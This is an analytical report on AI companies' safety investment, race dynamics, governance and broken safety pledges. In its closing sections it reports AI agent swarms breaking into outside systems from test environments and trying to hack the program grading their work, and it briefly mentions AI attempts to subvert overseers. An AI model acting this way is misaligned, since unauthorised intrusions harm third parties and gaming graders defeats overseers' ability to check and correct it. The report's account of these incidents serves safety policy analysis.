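An outsider can't tell from a single percentage what decisions went into it, so they need the records the company used to calculate it. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips. For a research job, the entry would list the chip type and hours, the person responsible, the code and data, and any AI agents the job started. For customer work, it would show whether the results were later used to train a model. The company would convert usage of different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories with help from AI, and estimate how much compute sat idle.

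The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. This is a good defence against relabelling, because a company that filed a sales feature under safety might have to describe it in public. An outside auditor would check the whole report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it first in the safety framework that California requires, and later somewhere with heavier penalties for false statements, such as their financial accounts.

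They acknowledge that the basic version would not withstand a determined effort to cheat, and argue that further auditing could keep the error to about 6%. An error of that size might be tolerable for checking a cap on capability research, which takes most of the compute, but it is too large for checking a minimum safety share when that share is only a few per cent. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on AI research would need audited reports of this kind, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

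This makes audited disclosure a more sensible first condition for a licence than a quota. A regulator could learn what companies do before deciding how much is enough, and companies would have less reason to distort their records while no target depended on them. Some of the records would be commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect them in confidence and publish totals for the whole industry. They also suggest that companies record how their staff divide their time, how often AI systems try to subvert the people overseeing them, and how many mistakes human reviewers miss. The last two would help a regulator judge whether a company's safety spending works.

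## Does competition punish safety or reward it?

How much a frontier developer spends on safety depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. In a race to the bottom, each company cuts its safety effort because it fears the others will cut theirs. In a race to the top, good safety practice wins a company staff, customers or a better reputation, and its rivals copy the practice to keep up. Both can happen in one industry at once, so it matters which is stronger for each kind of safety work.

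### Why carelessness can pay

North and South are invented companies that sell similar models, and the profits below are invented too. Each company can be careless or careful, and being careful means testing thoroughly and releasing late.

| | South is careful | South is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **North is careful** | North 40, South 40 | North 19, South 59 |
| **North is careless** | North 59, South 19 | North 38, South 38 |

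Each careless company also causes a loss of 60 to outsiders, which appears in neither company's accounts.

If South is careful, North earns 59 by being careless and 40 by being careful. If South is careless, North earns 38 by being careless and 19 by being careful. North therefore earns 19 more by being careless, whatever South does. South faces the same choice, so both are careless and earn 38 each. They would have earned 40 each if both had been careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

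The two companies make 76 between them when both are careless, compared with 80 if both were careful, and their carelessness also does 120 worth of damage to outsiders. Nearly all the loss therefore falls on people who have no say in the decision, and each company would gain only 2 if both became careful.

Repeating the choice does less to keep companies careful than one might hope. Suppose North and South face the same choice with every new model, and each promises to stay careful as long as the other does. A company that breaks the promise gains 19 once, then loses 2 on every later model because its rival turns careless too. The retaliation has to last for ten models before breaking the promise leaves the company worse off, and few companies in this industry can plan that far ahead.

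Different numbers would change this result. A careless company that had to bear even a third of the 60 itself would do better by being careful, and so would one that stood to lose a valuable licence. Whether real AI companies are in North's position therefore depends on how much speed they gain by cutting safety, how much of the harm they bear, and whether anybody pays them for taking care.

### A race with one winner

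*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so adding safety lowers a team's chance of winning.

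The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival's successful AI gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and in those cases it now runs the extra risk for nothing. The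 gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as teams multiply and as they grow more hostile. It rises with *µ*, because a large *µ* means that ability mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

If every team can see every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If it chose more safety, the rival would find it worth risking disaster to overtake it.

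With *µ* set at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a close rival has to cut safety to stay in front. Teams without this information do neither. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous too, but they can make it safer when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

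These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each team makes one decision and competes for a single prize, and its only reward for safety is avoiding a disaster. Real AI companies release several systems a year, share the market, and can change course when a rival does.

### When rivals might hold back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises steadily in the background. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk tends to grow with that company's lead over the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

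If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the companies "pace", meaning the leader goes no more than a chosen distance past the threshold, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. For risks in between, either pattern can persist, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Suppose that two companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and by 4% if both kept to the speed of safety research. If they start level at the threshold, pacing is better for both when the risk from racing is equivalent to a chance of disaster above 6% a year. Even then, a company that expects its rival to race may race too. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, but a race is still possible even if the research advances almost as fast as the companies can.

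The result differs from that of North and South mainly because of who gets hurt. North loses nothing by being careless when outsiders bear the harm, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies lose everything in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own lost profits, and note that any concern for the public would make restraint easier. Competition may therefore threaten work on keeping control of a model less than it threatens work on harms that spread slowly among other people, because a company that lost control could destroy itself. But executives who think the risk of disaster is near zero will race, however large the real risk is.

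Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing a rival's progress. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses once, and this knowledge is dangerous because it shows a team how much risk it has to take. In a long race, the same knowledge lets a company respond when a rival cheats. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break away. The long race describes the AI industry better, so the case for making companies disclose what they have built internally still holds despite the 2013 result.

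Disclosure can still go wrong in a more limited way. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops can never restart, and at high risk each company wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop, and disaster eventually becomes certain. The same is true if each suspects that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. At moderate levels of trust, slightly faster detection can make matters worse, because a company that will soon learn of its rival's stop has a reason to wait for the rival to stop first. The problem disappears only when detection is fast enough.

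People in an experiment behaved roughly as these models suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development immediately brought faster progress and more money, but it added to a risk borne by the player who chose it, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Unsafe play came from early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not just a taste for risk. Volunteers in a game are a poor guide to how a board of directors would act. Still, they raced even though the risk was their own, as it is for careless developers in the older model of *To regulate or not* (2019). North and South have less reason to hold back because they don't bear the risk themselves.

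### The race to the top

None of these models lets a careful company win customers or recruits because it is careful. Amodei thinks this omission is serious. He co-founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a successful company with good safety practices would lead the rest of the industry to follow, and he explains how this would happen in his November 2026 essay.

Amodei's main example is recruiting. Anthropic has hired thousands of people, he writes, and many of them came because of a particular practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Publishing works differently. Rivals can easily adopt published safety methods, and published risk analyses help outsiders judge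 the whole industry. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because no one directs it.

In North and South's table, carelessness is worth 19, so taking care has to attract more than 19 in business and talent to outweigh it. The source of that reward also matters. Suppose North alone is careful and gains 25 from admirers who would never have dealt with South. North now earns 44 and South still earns 59, so neither would gain by changing, and the industry ends up with one careful company and one careless one. If the 25 comes instead from engineers and customers who leave South, South's profit falls to 34, and it would do better to become careful and earn 40. Amodei's example is a good one because recruits who turn a company down for a stated reason are this second kind of reward. Published methods also help, by making care cheaper. If they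 cut the advantage of carelessness from 19 to 8, a much smaller reward is enough.

It is hard to tell whether the real reward is large enough. Amodei has seen many hiring decisions, but he is describing his own company's success, and there is little independent evidence on what buyers and staff reward.

In the clearest case of a buyer reacting to a company's limits, however, the buyer punished the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recounts how Anthropic refused to allow the US government all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a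 divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute concerns limits on use rather than safety research, and the government is an unusual customer. But Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay buying or ask for more protection in their contracts.

Sales in the third quarter of 2026 are weaker evidence. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. If business customers cared a great deal about such incidents, Anthropic should have gained on OpenAI in the following months. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic instead struggled relative to OpenAI, although its revenue still rose by 45% in three months. He attributes the slowdown to users' dislike of several Anthropic models, problems with the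 company's data retention, and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. The comparison can't isolate the effect of safety because so much else changed at once, but it suggests that customers noticed differences in model quality sooner than they noticed OpenAI's loss of control.

Training a model to follow instructions helps a company sell it, but a customer gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops a stranger from designing a virus, and can't easily tell whether the safeguard works. Staff are better informed than customers and may care more about dangers to the public. Competition for staff is probably the strongest part of Amodei's case, at least while a few hundred specialists are scarce enough to choose where they work. If AI agents take over more of the research, companies will have less need to please those specialists.

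Amodei doesn't claim that the race to the top is enough. He calls the race to the bottom "very real" and acknowledges a tension in his strategy. A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But by autumn 2026 he was asking governments to make other companies match what Anthropic had voluntarily promised to do.

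### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, is a useful check on the company's essays because a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits. But lawyers list every danger they can think of in these filings, so a warning is weak evidence that the company expects the event.

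In its SEC filing, Anthropic presents safety partly as its identity and partly as a business risk. It describes its corporate structure as consistent with its commitment to safety, and warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company admits its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have got around them. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also fears its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The presence of these dangers in the filing shows that a reputation for caution has drawbacks as well as benefits, though a company confident that the market rewards safety would still list them.

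Mowshowitz reads the filing as an attempt to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thinks the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A month earlier, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

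The two statements are compatible if every company slows down together, but hard to reconcile if Anthropic has to slow down alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that it will not do so. Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company with employee-like access), but it considers limits on speed useful only if they cover the whole industry. This is North's reasoning, which Anthropic has set out for investors despite being the company best known for resisting it.

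Anthropic has since gone somewhat further. In November Amodei announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A leading company can evidently accept some delay voluntarily, but six weeks is too short to show whether it would accept a lasting disadvantage.

### Who could order a delay?

Public shareholders are most often blamed for making companies put profit first, but Anthropic has arranged for them to have little power to do so. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty protects directors who give up some profit for safety, but it sets no minimum, so directors who gave up very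 little could also say they had balanced the interests.

Votes matter more than this duty, and Anthropic has divided them in an unusual way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out who holds what:

| Who | What they control | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1% of the vote on most matters, through one special share | The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days. |
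| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of a majority of the board | Its trustees have no financial stake and do not manage the company. |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of the vote, however many shares they own | The founders can outvote them. |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing, because their shares generally carry no vote | Their shares gain votes only if they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. |

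If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow the split among the public's shares. So public shareholders could decide questions that divide the founders, perhaps including whether to delay a profitable model.

The trustees have only indirect power, though they seem well placed to guard safety because they don't profit from a release. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose directors and give advice. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks to him like a good governance body rather than a safety body. Its four members in October were the head of a health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and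 a Harvard physicist.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Anthropic's policy leaves the final judgement on risk to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. But if they want to release a model largely because other companies' models already create the danger, so that Anthropic's would add little, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. That argument drives a race to the bottom, and the policy makes it harder to use but does not forbid it.

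Sharma, who helps write international standards for AI, would ask any such company who can stop a release, whether the company can afford the delay, and what happens to managers who ignore the rules. He suggests having the finance chief work out the effect of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. For Anthropic, the answer on delay is probably mixed. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand, which would cover a long wait, but also about $800 billion in commitments for computing power, which it must pay whether or not a model is on sale. A company free from shareholder pressure still faces pressure from suppliers and competitors.

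Outsiders who want more caution have no more influence than those who want more speed. Shareholders who want to enforce the trust's rules must together hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The structure protects the founders' judgement, which helps safety if that judgement is sound.

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, rather than founders or trustees. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, OpenAI too has run its business through a public benefit corporation. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and held about 26% of its shares at the time of the reorganisation. It therefore has more direct control than Anthropic's trust, which picks only a majority of the board. But it also has a large financial interest in the company it is meant to restrain, while Anthropic's trustees have none.

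An earlier version of OpenAI's arrangement showed how weak formal power can be. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. Any board that ordered a costly delay could meet the same resistance from staff whose wealth is in the company's shares, although the OpenAI dispute was not a clear contest between safety and profit. Anthropic's trustees have never faced such a revolt.

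### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. If both meant what they said, each company would pause if the others did, and an agreement should be easy to reach, but there are three obstacles.

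Competition law may deter AI companies from agreeing to slow down for safety. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to delay their products are restricting what customers can buy. Such an agreement may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. A court might be more lenient with AI companies, since an agreement on testing standards is easier to defend than a ban on price competition, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on that.

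Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals, because rivals can also agree to do less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement between AI companies on a common safety standard could similarly remove the pressure on each of them to exceed it.

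A company that decides on its own to publish safety methods or slow down faces little legal risk. Agreeing with competitors to limit training or release dates is much harder. Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. If a public authority sets the limit, the companies can follow that rule instead of making a deal with each other.

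Even if the law allowed a deal, companies would still mistrust each other. A company can see when a rival releases a model but not what the rival is training, and Fudenberg and Koh find that cheating becomes tempting in this hidden period before release. Amodei wants embedded evaluators mainly because they could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace. Audited records of computing power would serve the same purpose.

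Foreign rivals are the hardest to include. Amodei rejects a halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants companies in democracies to coordinate, and the United States to seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls. If American companies are ahead, they can slow down somewhat without losing their place. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports him on this, because a leader with a larger lead can put more effort into safety and still stay ahead. But nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, and a company that wants to race can always say it is too small to allow a slowdown.

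*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption behind this worry. People who favour racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the other side does. The paper argues that racing makes the other side more likely to race, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, so a country or company that races may be acting against its own interest. This is a fair objection to treating China's behaviour as fixed. But it doesn't show that China would slow down if America did, and a government that can't check whether China is slowing down has to guess.

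### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to control the speed of AI development. The letter had more than 1,300 signatures by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported it.

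Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

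This timing is only weak evidence that companies become readier to hold back as they come to fear a disaster that would hurt them too, because a company in North's position would make the same appeal even if it had no intention of slowing down. North earns 21 more when South is careful than when South is careless, whatever North does, so it gains by persuading South to slow down. The biggest companies might also welcome a slower race because it would preserve their positions, and Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have already warned of this.

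The employees' signatures are slightly more persuasive, since many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if their companies slowed down. The signatures also bear on Amodei's claim about recruits, because they suggest that a good number of the people these companies compete to hire care about safety. But signing a letter is much easier than turning down a job, and the signers asked for government help with tools for pacing, not for any one company to slow down first. Admitting evaluators and delaying a training run are better signs of sincerity than the letter or the executives' support, because Anthropic gives something up by doing them even if its rivals do nothing.

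## Have companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

The executives who asked for a slower race in 2026 had made safety promises before, and many of those are now old enough to check. Since 2023, frontier developers have promised to set aside computing power for safety research, test models before release, protect model weights, and stop work on any model that became too dangerous. None of these promises came with a penalty for breaking it.

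### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by that date to this work. This was a fixed amount, and OpenAI did not say how it would spread it over the four years. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 1% of its compute three years later.

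The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune magazine reported the same month that the team had never received close to the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

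Leike's remark is the most direct evidence that commercial pressure was the reason. He was leaving after a long disagreement with management, but Fortune's sources gave a similar account, and a fast-growing company had obvious other uses for the chips. This looks like the clearest broken promise, and outsiders learned of it only because people left and talked.

### Promises to governments

Also in July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments at the White House. These included having outsiders help test models before release, protecting unreleased weights, and reporting publicly what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), counting only what each had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and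 the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

A company may have scored zero only because it published nothing, since a detailed description of its defences would help a thief. But weight security was still unfinished three years later, when Anthropic gave it as a main reason for delaying a model.

The 2023 promise to test models before release also left a gap, because companies often use a model widely among their own staff first. OpenAI has disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. That is compatible with its promise, but it leaves the internal period largely unexamined.

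In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count 12 companies that have adopted such frameworks.

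A company gives up little by publishing a safety framework, but it could fall behind its competitors if it stops work on a model. The largest companies have since loosened their promises to stop.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would need, though it left the higher levels mostly undefined. Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

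Williams and Freund recount that the commitment had an exception from the start. At first, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

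In May 2025 Anthropic changed the definition of a safeguard shortly before it had to apply it. Its third level of security had been meant to protect against all insiders except the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. On 14 May the company extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders, and it activated that level later the same month. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's filters, so theft by a few employees mattered less. The argument is reasonable, but a company under pressure to launch could change a standard in the same way with a worse argument.

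The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism). A company statement reported by Firstpost also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

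These statements show that, by the company's own account, competition weakened a safety promise, but it was not the only reason. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some of the strongest security measures may also be impossible for any single company to achieve. A RAND report described the highest level of protection for model weights as "currently not possible".

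### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic still commits to some things whatever its rivals do. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a list of safety goals and grade itself on them, and issue a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The promises to delay now depend on other companies:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
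| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it does |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

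None of these covers a close race against at least one careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. In the earlier example, North would now be promising to be careful if South is careful or far behind. To keep such a promise, a company has to know what its rivals are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think it did, and that some now regard every such commitment as worthless. Williams and Freund were also unhappy with the change at first but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and that if it had kept the pledge and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to play down how much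 risk its own model added. They preferred an honest retreat with more disclosure, but worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the disclosure. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for regulation.

Anthropic announced the change on the day it took effect and wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it did not violate the pledge in the ordinary sense. But it withdrew the pledge before keeping it could require any sacrifice, which does not help anyone who had relied on it. The change is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had told governments in Seoul, that it would not build a model whose risks it could not contain. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July 2026 and kept the commitments tied to competitors.

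In April 2025, OpenAI had added an exception of its own to the policy that governs its tests for dangerous abilities. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the exception applies only if the overall level of risk does not increase. That condition is weaker than it sounds, because once one company has released a dangerous model, every later company can truthfully argue that its own model adds little risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for a model's ability to spread disinformation.

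OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lets managers accept or reject the recommendations of the internal safety group that assesses the danger. A board committee oversees their decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI said this framework remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

### An outside scorecard

The most detailed comparison of the companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Staff at the non-profit gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, test results and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

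| Company | Overall score | Safety framework | Preparation for extreme risks | Has it published a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
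| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) signed the Seoul commitments. Sixteen months after the deadline, neither had published the framework it promised.

The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases making the pledge depend on what competitors did. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts also found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, paid some of their outside testers.

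The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts share its worries about advanced AI. Some of the indicators also reward companies for agreeing or cooperating with the institute, such as by endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, or by answering the institute's questionnaire. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own controls.

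Another panel might well have given different grades, and the institute acknowledges that it can't check what companies say about themselves. The finding about the pause pledges is more reliable, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the companies' policies. The gap in grades between companies with a framework and those without is harder to interpret, because publishing safety documents by itself raises a company's grade.

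### The summer of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a different weakness in these promises. Much of what companies had promised since 2023 concerned precautions before release, but OpenAI's models caused the harm while the company was still testing them. Amodei describes how individual agents in the swarm sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and how the swarm tried to hack the program that was marking its work. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

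Amodei runs a competitor, but he also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. The company has reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta has also disclosed an incident.

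OpenAI responded with the two-week halt in reinforcement learning and the heavier monitoring described earlier. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the story broke during Altman's speech at a product launch. If the New York Times report is right, staff saw a danger but had no power to make the company act on it. That alone would not prove that the executives dismissed the warnings because of competition.

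Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This may have relieved some pressure, but the sacrifice was limited because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

The same day, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

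1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

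The accord would be a real advance on the promises of 2023, because it covers training as well as release and calls for the independent review that the Future of Life Institute's experts had found almost nowhere in June. But the signatories face no penalty if they ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they will help decide what counts as compliance. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

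### When Anthropic held back

Anthropic has made several sacrifices that nobody could have forced it to make. Earlier in 2026 it restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and in June it released a successor with added safeguards. In September it promised to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had begun work.

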